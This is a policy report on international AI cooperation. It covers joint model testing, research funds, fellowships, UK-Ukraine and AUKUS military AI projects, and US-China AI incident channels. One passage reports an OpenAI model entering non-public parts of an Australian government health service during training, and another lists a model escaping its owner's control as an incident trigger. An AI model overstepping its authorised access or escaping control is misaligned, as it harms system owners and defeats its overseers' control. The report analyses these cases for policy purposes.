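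Since then the AI Security Institute (AISI) has again had access that ordinary customers lack. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both models broke into a simulated company network that had no planted weaknesses.

Parliament could give AISI legal powers over companies that sell AI in Britain, but an American company would still face conflicting demands from the two governments if Washington ordered it to withhold an unreleased model. A bilateral agreement could resolve this more directly by giving the partner's institute access to a model within a fixed number of days after the home government's review. Washington might accept this in exchange for British test results and agreed security standards.

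### A shared fund and twinned universities

Israel and the United States have paid for joint research through a common fund since 1977. The Binational Industrial Research and Development Foundation, or BIRD, has an endowment of $110 million, to which the two governments contributed equally. It pays up to half the cost of a project that an American and an Israeli company develop together. The companies repay the grant from their revenue if the product sells and owe nothing if it fails. BIRD takes no shares in the companies and no rights to their inventions.

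BIRD says it has supported about 1,000 projects, which have led to more than $10 billion in sales. That figure overstates the fund's effect, because many of the companies would have sold something without a grant. Its survival for almost half a century is more impressive. The fund has an endowment, so it doesn't depend on annual budget votes, but politics still affects it. The founding agreement barred projects in territory that Israel captured in 1967. The two governments lifted this restriction in 2020, but in 2023 the Biden administration told American agencies not to support research there. The fund kept operating throughout these changes.

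An AI fund with the same $110 million endowment would earn $4.4 million a year at a 4% return, enough for three grants of about $1.5 million. BIRD can fund more because it also receives repayments and extra government money for particular fields. The AI fund would suit small projects on testing, medicine or software security, but could not pay to train a frontier model.

Companies pledged $110 million to two American-Japanese university partnerships in April 2024, when Prime Minister Fumio Kishida visited Washington. Amazon and Nvidia promised $50 million for the University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba. Microsoft, Arm, SoftBank and a group of Japanese companies promised $60 million for Carnegie Mellon and Keio universities. The two governments brokered and announced the partnerships, which the universities run.

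The American government's National AI Research Institutes each receive up to $4 million a year for five years, so the Japanese partnerships could fund work on the scale of five or six of them. Professors stay in their own jobs and can start without waiting for a new institution. But several of the sponsors sell chips or cloud services, and have more reason to fund research that uses their products than research that might lead governments to restrict those products. The partnerships also depend on the sponsors' continued interest, since neither has an endowment like BIRD's.

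### The US-China Clean Energy Research Center

Rivals have also run a joint research centre. In November 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, with a budget of $150 million over five years. Each country supplied half and spent it on its own researchers. The American half was $37.5 million from the government, matched by universities and companies. The centre had no shared building. Its research groups, each with one American and one Chinese director, worked on cleaner coal, electric vehicles and efficient buildings.

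American companies worried about losing their inventions, so the governments agreed on rules for intellectual property and each group adopted a detailed plan for applying them. Members kept the rights to anything they brought to the group or invented alone. Partners who invented something together shared the rights and negotiated licences.

Researchers in the two countries published hundreds of papers and filed dozens of patent applications, but made few of the inventions together. Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown University scholar who studied the centre's early years, found that the rules reassured some participants, but that some companies still kept their most valuable technology out of the collaboration. Those companies could join and learn about the Chinese market at very little risk, which helps to explain why the two countries' researchers did so much of their work separately.

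The governments extended the centre in 2014 and later added research on water and trucks. They didn't renew it when the second phase ended around 2020. By then the Trump administration had little enthusiasm for climate research or for working with Chinese partners.

The same rules would work less well for an AI centre. A patent protects an invention even after it is published, but AI developers protect much of their work by keeping it secret. Once a partner has copied the code or learned a training method, a legal claim may be worth little, especially in a rival's courts. The United States and China also limited their 1979 science agreement to basic research when they renewed it in December 2024, and Washington said that it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies. A joint AI centre would therefore need a new agreement, and would probably have to start with subjects that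 neither side minds the other learning about.

### What fellowships transfer

Published papers leave out much of the skill that research requires. Physicists in Moscow once measured extremely low energy losses in sapphire crystals, and Western laboratories failed to match the results for about 20 years. The sociologist Harry Collins found that a group in Glasgow succeeded only after members of the two teams had worked in each other's laboratories. Much of what they passed on was tacit knowledge, which the Russians could show more easily than they could write down. AI testing involves similar skill. The people testing o1 had to judge whether a failure reflected the model's limits or a badly written prompt, and a visitor learns to do that best by sitting next to someone who does it well.

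Contacts take less time to form. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, organisers assigned researchers at random to rooms for 90-minute sessions on possible joint projects. Two researchers who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, though the chance for any one pair remained well below 1%.

Exchanges can take decades to influence policy, and their influence is hard to predict. Alexander Yakovlev, who later helped to design Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, studied at Columbia University in 1958–59 under the first American-Soviet student exchange. So did Oleg Kalugin, who was working for the KGB and got his introduction to the United States through the exchange.

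The US-India AI Fellowship mainly helps its fellows make contacts. Two linked think tanks, the Observer Research Foundation in India and ORF America, chose 20 early- and mid-career professionals, ten from each country, for a programme from October 2024 to September 2025. *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (Kuehn and Nandi, 2025) describes meetings in Abu Dhabi, New Delhi and Washington, with online lectures and workshops in between. Some fellows also attended conferences in Armenia and France. The book has 16 chapters on subjects including compute, weather forecasting, defence and AI fairness.

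The programme's ten fellows from each side could form 100 cross-border pairs. It probably transferred little technical skill, because the fellows met at conferences and seminars rather than working in each other's laboratories. The foundation's president, Samir Saran, credits it with "a new network of leaders". He may be right, but ambitious professionals tend to build networks anyway. The organisers could measure what the programme added by comparing the fellows after five years with applicants who narrowly missed selection. They could count joint papers, shared software and moves into government, and ask how often fellows still consult colleagues they met on the programme.

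Research on the older Fulbright programme comes closer to such a comparison. Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie studied foreign scientists who took doctorates in the United States. Some had Fulbright visas that required them to go home for at least two years, while otherwise similar students could stay. Scientists from poor countries published less if they left the United States, but those from rich countries lost little. Scientists in countries with weaker research systems also cited the Fulbright group's work more than the comparison group's, which suggests that those who returned took useful knowledge with them. A return rule can therefore help a fellow's home country while harming the fellow's career.

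### Visas, vetting and emigration

Most people who take long research posts abroad face fewer obligations to return. More than four-fifths of Indians who earn American science and engineering doctorates are still in the United States five years later. India may gain contacts and investment from them, but it loses their daily work and teaching. In December 2024, the State Department made it easier for some exchange visitors to stay by removing India and China from the list of countries whose visitors must return home for two years because of their skills. Visitors with government funding can still face this requirement.

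Immigration policy can also make a fellowship less useful. In September 2025, the month of the US-India fellows' last meeting in Washington, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Indians receive about seven in ten of these visas. Introducing Indian specialists to American employers achieves less if the employers cannot afford to hire them.

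Security checks are stricter for some partners than for others. Britain requires many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, including Indians, to obtain clearance before they apply for a visa, but exempts Americans, Canadians and Japanese, among others. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The June order on Anthropic's models went further, because it covered foreigners from every country. Read literally, it would have stopped a British scientist on secondment to CAISI from using the models that the two institutes were supposed to study together.

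### Openness and research security

Research security means stopping joint work from leaking sensitive knowledge or technology to a third state. The trade association techUK considers it central to the Technology Prosperity Deal. Governments worry about exchanges because of cases like Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer who spent a year at Columbia as an exchange student. A partner's laboratory can also be easier to steal from than the original developer. The problem is worse for tacit skills, because an audit can't take back what a visitor has learned.

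Heavy restrictions also do damage. A study of more than 113,000 American scientists found that, after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere. The difference was larger when citations were taken into account. Few of these scientists were investigated, so fear of an inquiry seems to have been enough to change behaviour.

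Advocates of openness also cite evidence that international papers have more influence. Analysts at Georgetown University compared publications from ten countries and regions between 2010 and 2019, and found that papers with authors in several countries were more likely to be among the most cited. In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues use this finding to argue for more joint work. Leading scientists are more likely to have foreign partners in the first place, which weakens the argument because their papers might be highly cited anyway.

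The o1 test suggests a workable compromise. The institutes used open testing software and published their methods and most of their scores, while Britain held back its biology results. Governments could likewise restrict model weights, details of unrepaired software flaws and instructions for defeating safeguards, and leave most other research open. That would protect dangerous information more precisely than banning researchers from certain countries. It would not address people whose expertise is itself sensitive, such as engineers who know how to train frontier models. Vetting them before a placement makes more sense than restricting them afterwards.

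### A multilateral institute

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed in 2022 combining several of these functions in one Multilateral AI Research Institute. An American university would host the institute, which would have a laboratory for technical and policy research and offer fellowships, workshops and short residencies. The US National Science Foundation would set it up through a cooperative agreement, which gives the agency a larger role than an ordinary grant. The US government would pay the start-up costs, and partner governments would contribute later and share in its governance.

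The most useful part of the plan is the founding agreement, in which members would settle default rules on research security, data, intellectual property and money. Researchers from every member country could then work under the same terms, without a new negotiation for each project. A permanent site would also let visitors learn by working alongside the staff, which the US-India fellowship could not offer.

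An institute with a single site depends on its host country. Under the plan, foreign governments would help run the institute, but American officials would still decide who could enter the country, and Congress would decide each year whether to keep funding it. Zhang and colleagues also wanted the institute to promote democratic values and AI governance, which were closer to the US government's priorities in 2022 than they are now. Paired institutes can survive such a change because each government keeps its own staff and tools. AISI continued to operate during the September dispute, though without the newest American models. A multilateral institute would also have needed the same companies' cooperation to get those models.

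## Joint development of military AI

Partners in a military project have to share more and agree on more than the partners in the joint test of o1, which ended with a report, because they want software that both armed forces can use, often to find or attack targets. Britain and Ukraine began such a project on 24 August 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a declaration in Kyiv on military AI. Ukraine brings more than four years of data from its war with Russia, and Britain brings researchers and technology companies.

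### The UK-Ukraine declaration

The Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) sets out three pillars for the partnership. Under the first, the governments plan to build models together, give engineers secure access to the data and computers they need, and jointly test whether the models are fit for use (assurance). Under the industry pillar, companies will develop and deploy AI for military problems that the governments have agreed on. Under the third, universities will study autonomy, assurance, cyber security and synthetic data (artificial examples that can stand in for scarce or secret footage).

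Each country keeps control of its own data, and national laws on exports and intellectual property still apply. The governments will start with pilot projects, and both must agree before either shares the results with allies. They promise further arrangements "within the next few months", but the declaration contains no budget and creates no legal obligations. It also does not mention the laws of war or human control of weapons, although even the United States and China have made statements on human control.

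Ukraine is opening Avengers AI Labs, a defence ministry platform for training models on battlefield images. Britain's contribution is less specific. The Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) offers Ukraine the backing of British universities, researchers and companies. Britain will notice at once if its companies can't log in to Avengers, but Ukraine will struggle to tell whether Britain has delivered its share.

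The declaration built on earlier arrangements. In June 2025 Britain and Ukraine agreed to feed front-line data into British drone production, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). Ukraine opened its data to allies for training drone software in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). A month later it promised German partners similar access, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. But it had not let a foreign country use the platform itself before its arrangement with Britain, Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, called that arrangement "world-first access to real battlefield data", although Ukraine had already shared such data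 with allies.

Most of the practical questions remain for later arrangements. They arise roughly in the order in which a project runs:

| Stage | What the partners must agree on | What commonly blocks them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Whose need comes first, and what counts as success | Reluctance to reveal weaknesses |
| Sharing data | What to release, how soon and to whom | Secrecy and vetting |
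| Training | Where to do it, and who owns the model | Ownership disputes and export rules |
| Testing | Realistic conditions and acceptable error rates | Secret results, too few realistic trials |
| Fielding | Which weapons the model may guide, and what a human must decide | Different weapons law |
| Updating | Who may change the model, and how quickly | Repeated tests and approvals |

### Uses of Ukraine's battlefield data

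Avengers Labs holds about 5 million frames labelled to show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow and manage the battle. Ukraine used the frames to train a detection system that now analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Other models trained on the data steer a drone during the last part of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target, which helps when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Some let a drone search an assigned area, find a target by itself and "act in accordance with the mission logic".

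More than 30 Ukrainian companies use the Avengers Labs platform, and three of the products they have tested there are in use on the battlefield, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. Over 100 use a related service, Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies* describes dozens of AI systems at the front, including some that navigate without GPS, spot camouflaged equipment, control automatic guns or forecast what the enemy will do.

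The 70% figure is hard to interpret because the ministry has not explained how it counted missed targets or said how often the system raises false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a detector can find most targets by flagging nearly everything.

Britain's pilot projects are much further from combat. Three companies, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are involved in two projects. One uses buried fibre-optic cables as sensors. Footsteps or digging nearby slightly disturb the light in the cable, and software learns to recognise the pattern. In August Britain was about to install the system at a defence site to guard against protesters and spies. The government has not said which Ukrainian data the project uses, and drone images would do little to help recognise footsteps. The other project, on low-power AI chips for drones, was still exploratory.

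Britain may soon use Ukraine's Avengers Labs data more as Ukraine does. A defence source said Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

### Choosing a problem and sharing the data

In *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, several developers told Euromaidan Press that data is useful only once a team knows what problem it wants to solve. One who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard said that spotting a Shahed attack drone at long range is a different task from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres. Models for night thermal cameras and daylight cameras also need separate training and tests. An agreement between two governments to "detect drones" therefore leaves most of the task undefined, including the type of drone, the range and the camera.

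Their needs also differ. Ukraine wants tools that work against Russia now, while Britain must prepare for the Arctic, the open sea and enemies it has not yet fought. A precise request can also reveal a weakness, since asking for help against one type of drone shows that the drone is getting through.

In September Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers. It is particularly interested in systems that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails. This suits both countries, because Russian jamming causes these problems.

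The British companies will get limited access. Livingstone reports that Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of data to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Users work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the images. Ukraine also screens companies for sanctions and for Russian owners, managers and business interests. These precautions make sense, since footage can reveal where units operate and how they choose targets. But the delay makes the data less valuable, because a model trained on older images could miss a decoy that Russia introduced recently. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that constant updating is Ukraine's advantage.

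Labelled frames are much scarcer than raw footage. At 25 frames a second, 5 million labelled frames would make up only 56 hours of video, whereas Ukraine's detector would process almost 17,000 hours a month if each of the 100,000 monthly feeds lasted ten minutes. Labelling 5 million frames at one minute each would take one person about 50 working years. Access to Avengers saves Britain that effort, but any labelling mistakes will carry over into British models.

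### Training the model and owning the result

British developers can't take the images home, but they must take something out of the secure perimeter for British forces to use, most obviously the model's weights. The weights can retain traces of the training data, and researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from some models. Ukraine therefore has reason to inspect a model before it leaves, and to care who gets it next.

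Ownership of a jointly developed model is hard to divide. A British company might bring a model it has spent years developing and improve it with Ukrainian data. The US-China Clean Energy Research Center let partners keep what they brought and share what they invented together, but nobody can separate a trained model into a British part and a Ukrainian part. The governments could instead give both armed forces a permanent right to use the model and require both countries' consent to sell it elsewhere. The declaration does not settle this. Ukrainian companies sign licences with their defence ministry, and the licence terms for British companies could settle much of the question.

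Export rules apply to military software as well as hardware. A British company generally needs a licence from its own government to send such software to Ukraine, and American approval too if the product contains controlled American technology. The United States relaxed its rules in 2024 for Britain and Australia, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact, but the exemption doesn't cover Ukraine. British engineers may therefore find it simpler to leave American components out of joint projects with Ukraine.

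Computing power is a smaller obstacle for drones than for some other projects. A model that identifies vehicles from a small drone has to fit on the drone's own chip, so training it takes far less computing power than training a military model that processes sonar data and recommends weapons. Sofi argues that the sonar models need computers on the scale of the US Department of Energy's largest machines. Australia is building a top-secret cloud with Amazon, due in 2027, but Sofi expects each allied project on commercial clouds to need its own security arrangements.

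### Testing, or "joint assurance"

Assurance means gathering evidence that a system works well enough for a particular use. Testers usually start with images that the developers have never seen, and report errors separately for night, bad weather, distance and type of target. They then try the model on real equipment, with jamming and decoys. For a weapon, they also need to know how often the model mistakes civilians for soldiers.

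The partners have to agree on how many errors they can accept. Suppose a hypothetical detector finds 70% of targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clips that contain none. If 50 clips in every 1,000 show a target, it will correctly flag 35 and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of its alerts will be false. That may be acceptable when a Ukrainian analyst checks each alert before anyone fires, but not when a drone attacks by itself.

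Results from Ukraine may also not carry over elsewhere. A model trained to recognise Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields could confuse them with farm machinery in Estonia, or fail with a different camera. Britain needs its own tests for such conditions. It can also learn much from how systems fail in Ukrainian combat, which no exercise fully reproduces, but only if Ukraine shares those failures. Both countries have reason to withhold records of failures, because an enemy who obtained them could use them to defeat the system.

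### Fielding and updating

Each country has to check the legality of a weapon for itself, though partners can use the same test results. Britain and Ukraine belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons. The United States has not joined it, but its military carries out its own reviews.

Britain has also banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, while Ukraine has not. British law makes it an offence to help someone else use them. A guidance model works in much the same way whatever the drone carries, so a British company that supplied the model could come close to breaking the law without building any munition. The treaty behind the ban allows military cooperation with countries that have not joined it, but the partners would benefit from listing the permitted weapons in advance.

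Human control is less clear-cut. In 2022 Britain said that it opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". A Ukrainian drone that searches an area and attacks according to its mission logic might meet that standard if a commander sets tight limits on the place, time and type of target, but it might fail if the area is a town. The standard is loosely worded, so the two governments would have to decide whether each use meets it.

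Updates make joint testing and approval harder, because the approved version soon goes out of date. Retraining a model to recognise a new vehicle can make it worse at recognising an old one, so testers must repeat their earlier checks. If each version needs two rounds of testing, legal review and export approval, soldiers at the front will be using old software. The partners could approve routine changes in advance, such as adding training images of familiar vehicles, and keep full reviews for changes that add new types of target or reduce the human role.

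Updates should also go to a few units before the rest. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. A bad update to a shared military model could disable both countries' drones just as quickly.

### The AUKUS trials and the American-Japanese project

Australia, Britain and the United States have already tried exchanging AI models. In April 2023 they flew a mixed group of drones over Upavon, in southern England, in a trial organised by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. More than 70 people took part. The drones worked as a swarm to detect and track military vehicles in real time. The vehicles included British Challenger 2 tanks, an old self-propelled gun and a Soviet-designed armoured vehicle.

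During the flights, the teams retrained models to handle changing conditions and exchanged them between the three countries. The governments called both steps world firsts. Retraining usually means labelling new images, adjusting the model's weights and sending the new file to the drone. An exchange also requires the partners' drones to run the same software and supply images in a form the model can use.

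The trial showed that the partners could overcome these technical obstacles in a small exercise. Its public results don't include detection rates, false alarms or a comparison with unshared models, so they don't show that the exchange improved performance. No opponent was trying to fool the drones either. The partners made a later trial in Australia harder by exposing robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack and lasers.

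The United States and Japan agreed in December 2023 to research AI for uncrewed aircraft that could fly alongside Japan's next fighter. They do not appear to have published results. Export controls could complicate the project, because Japan is developing the fighter with Britain and Italy and would probably need US permission to show them American software.

### The UK-US partnership on AI and autonomy

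The partnership with the United States that Burnham announced in New York on 22 September 2026 is less developed than Britain's work with Ukraine. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes only the "launch of work" on it. Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, part of the defence ministry, will work with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in the US Department of War. They are to speed up the delivery of AI and autonomous systems that the two forces can use together to detect threats and help protect infrastructure, sea lanes and airspace.

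The announcement specifies no joint project, deadline or budget. The £100 million reported in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) is for the British taskforce, which the ministry had launched months earlier.

The same announcement reported a more tangible result from AUKUS. A week earlier, in British waters, a 12-metre undersea drone built in Plymouth had fired a heavyweight torpedo developed by the United States and Australia. Neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. In 2025, Peter Dean and Alice Nason complained that the technology side of AUKUS had produced regulatory reform but no military capabilities, a criticism Sofi endorses. The firing partly answers that complaint, but it is evidence about hardware, and the government did not say that AI had any part in finding the target or deciding to fire.

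Koopman points out that the partnership raises questions about Britain's reliance on American technology. Britain's defence ministry already works with the American company Palantir on AI for faster decisions and better targeting, as the UK Government announced in *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. Closer links with American forces will make it harder to choose a different supplier. Two days after Burnham's announcement, Washington asked companies to withhold models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

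Britain's partnerships with Ukraine and the United States could also conflict. Britain has said that if a British company trains a model on Ukrainian data, the government will share the results with other allies only by mutual agreement. If the company then builds the model into an American system, Washington may control whether the improved version can go back to Ukraine. Keeping the Ukrainian-trained model separate would avoid this, but it would also reduce the integration that the American partnership is supposed to provide.

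### When two forces depend on the same model

Interoperability means that two forces' equipment can work together. For AI, this requires common formats for images, locations and alerts, and common definitions, such as whether a burnt-out tank still counts as a tank. Two countries can use different detection models and connect them through a common interface, just as people can exchange emails using different programs.

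Sharing a model is cheaper, and a fix by one force can help both, but both may then make the same mistakes. Suppose a British and a Ukrainian detector each miss 30 of every 100 enemy vehicles. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same vehicle only nine times in 100, but if they run the same model on the same images, both will miss the same 30.

Different models can share weaknesses too. Images designed to fool one model often fool another trained for a similar task. British and Ukrainian companies that train models on Avengers data will use the same labels and images mostly from the same kinds of camera, so their models' errors will probably overlap even if the companies share no code. The true figure in the example would then be between nine and 30.

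When two armies use the same model, an enemy that learns to defeat it gains an advantage over both. Some Ukrainian drones will crash and fall into Russian hands with their models on board. Russian engineers who extract a model can test thousands of camouflage patterns against it until one fools it. If Britain uses the same model, that pattern will fool British systems too, even if British forces have not fought.

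Shared aircraft have caused a similar problem. In November 2023 an American Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people on board. The United States grounded its entire Osprey fleet for three months, and Japan, the only other country that flies Ospreys, grounded its own. That was inconvenient in peacetime, but in a war two forces that share a faulty AI model might have to choose between using it and doing without their drones.

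The AUKUS countries have accepted some of this risk in hunting submarines. In December 2023 they announced that they would use common AI algorithms on their P-8 patrol aircraft to process data from each country's sonobuoys, the floating devices that listen for submarines. This lets each crew use the others' recordings, but a submarine that the common software misses could go undetected by all three countries' patrols. A second detector trained on different data would catch some of the errors. Partners could share a data format while each maintains its own model, though a small country may not be able to afford one.

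### Deterrence, speed and responsibility

Supporters of joint development argue that it makes an attack less likely to succeed and therefore less attractive. The British-Ukrainian declaration calls the "technological edge of democracies" a foundation of deterrence. Drones that keep working under jamming would increase an attacker's losses in seizing territory, and partners can probably develop them sooner by pooling combat data and engineers. But a capability deters only an enemy that knows about it, and the partners have good reason to keep the details secret. Russia also kept fighting despite earlier Ukrainian advances in AI. The argument that joint work helps Ukraine defend itself is more convincing than the argument that it would prevent the next war.

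Joint testing might also make the weapons safer. A second team can question assumptions that the developers share, and Ukrainian soldiers see failures that British testers would not think to stage. But this works only if the second team can delay a system that fails. The declaration commits the partners to joint assurance but gives neither country's testers that power, and it emphasizes speed. Britain invited proposals from companies within about a month of signing it.

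The urgency is reasonable for Ukraine, where a late system can lead to more deaths than an imperfect one. Britain, by contrast, has time to test a targeting model thoroughly before its own forces use it. If Ukraine fields joint models first, Britain will learn from the results, while civilians near the front and Ukrainian soldiers will bear most of the risk.

Joint work also makes it harder to establish who is to blame for a mistake. This can be difficult even when the countries did not develop the system together, as with the Patriot missile system. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile. A British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad, that the operators had about a minute to decide and lacked a full picture of the airspace, and that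 the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

A joint model would add more people to that list. Suppose Ukrainian staff mislabel ambulances as military trucks, a British company trains a model on the images, both governments approve it, and a Ukrainian drone destroys an ambulance. Under international law, Ukraine would generally be responsible for the attack. Britain could share responsibility for an unlawful attack if it had knowingly helped, but knowledge is hard to prove, and the rule gives governments some reason not to investigate too closely.

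The partners could reduce the confusion by agreeing, before they field anything, to record which data and version each weapon used, name an official in each country who approves every release, and open the records to a joint investigation after an accident. It would be much harder to agree on these terms after a strike had gone wrong. Both sides would have to accept some embarrassment, and Ukraine would have to release sensitive operational details during a war.

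## Agreements between rivals: warning channels and human control of weapons

If a weapon shared by Britain and Ukraine failed, they might argue about whose fault it was, but neither would suspect the other of an attack. The United States and China would have to consider that possibility, because an AI system from one country that damaged something in the other could look like the start of a war, even if nobody had ordered it to act. The two governments have therefore discussed modest commitments to warn each other about dangerous AI events and to keep humans in charge of certain weapons.

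### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American summary. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the idea to five years of unofficial talks between the American think tank and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The presidents signed nothing and did not define human control.

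Reports that Donald Trump and Xi signed an AI "safety pact" in Beijing in May 2026 appear to be wrong. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. The presidents did agree to start talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

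They also promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which has little to do with strategic stability in Schelling's sense, which concerns the incentive to strike first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said that the relationship rests partly on respect for each country's territory, social system and "core interests", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing counts Taiwan among those interests.

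On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides met within their regular trade consultations (Global Times (2026), in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*), so the first officials to discuss the subject were those who mainly handle tariffs.

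Both governments published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington on 26 September, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions one after the other.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording | Status |
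|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (November 2024) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment | In both summaries |
| Dialogue (September 2026) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | In both summaries |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | In both summaries |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | In both summaries |
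| Testing models before release | On the agenda Bessent expects | None | Bessent's remarks only |
| Military decisions (November 2026) | No "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | None | Bessent's remarks only |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters only if the governments later disagree about which systems the channel covers.

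Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reported that Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but this was his own position rather than a joint commitment. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on unspecified guardrails, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the leaders' differences.

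Bessent made a much stronger claim about military decisions in a television interview the next day. He said Xi and Trump had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account in Xinhua contains no such agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent may be right about what Xi and Trump told each other, but China's only public commitment to the United States on AI and weapons is still the 2024 sentence about nuclear use.

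The two armed forces are negotiating separately. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By mid-November disagreements within the American administration had slowed the work, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026). An older forum on safety at sea met in Shanghai during the week of the summit and reviewed how well the two forces had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft (China Military Online, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, 2026).

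### How an incident channel would work

The governments have published no rules for the AI channel. Nobody outside government knows who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A week after the September announcement, Brown still described the system as one Washington was going to propose (*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). Earlier agreements on nuclear and naval accidents suggest how the two governments could settle these questions.

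**What triggers a message.** A short list based on effects would avoid arguments over what counts as AI. It could cover four events:

- An AI system has entered computers in the other country without permission, or is likely to.
- A model capable of serious cyberattacks has been stolen or has escaped its owner's control.
- A military AI system has malfunctioned in a way that the other side could mistake for an attack.
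- A government detects unexplained interference with its missile warning or nuclear command systems.

The first is realistic. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training exercise. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had an incident to report. The threshold for warnings needs care, because staff who receive one about every stray program will stop reading them. Brookings has suggested several ways to rank the possible causes of AI-driven military crises, including by their probability and the severity of their effects on civilians. Negotiators could use such a ranking to decide what goes on the list.

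The developer will often know about an incident first, so each government needs a domestic rule that makes companies report quickly. The government should then send its warning through an office staffed day and night. The US State Department has run one for nuclear messages to Moscow since 1988. The Treasury, which has led the AI talks, has no comparable experience. China would need an office with the authority to reply before senior leaders have met.

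A fixed warning form in both languages would save time. The sender would identify the affected networks, describe what the system has done, state whether any government agency ordered it, and explain how to block it. The sender could do this without revealing model weights or training methods. According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan has likewise suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details.

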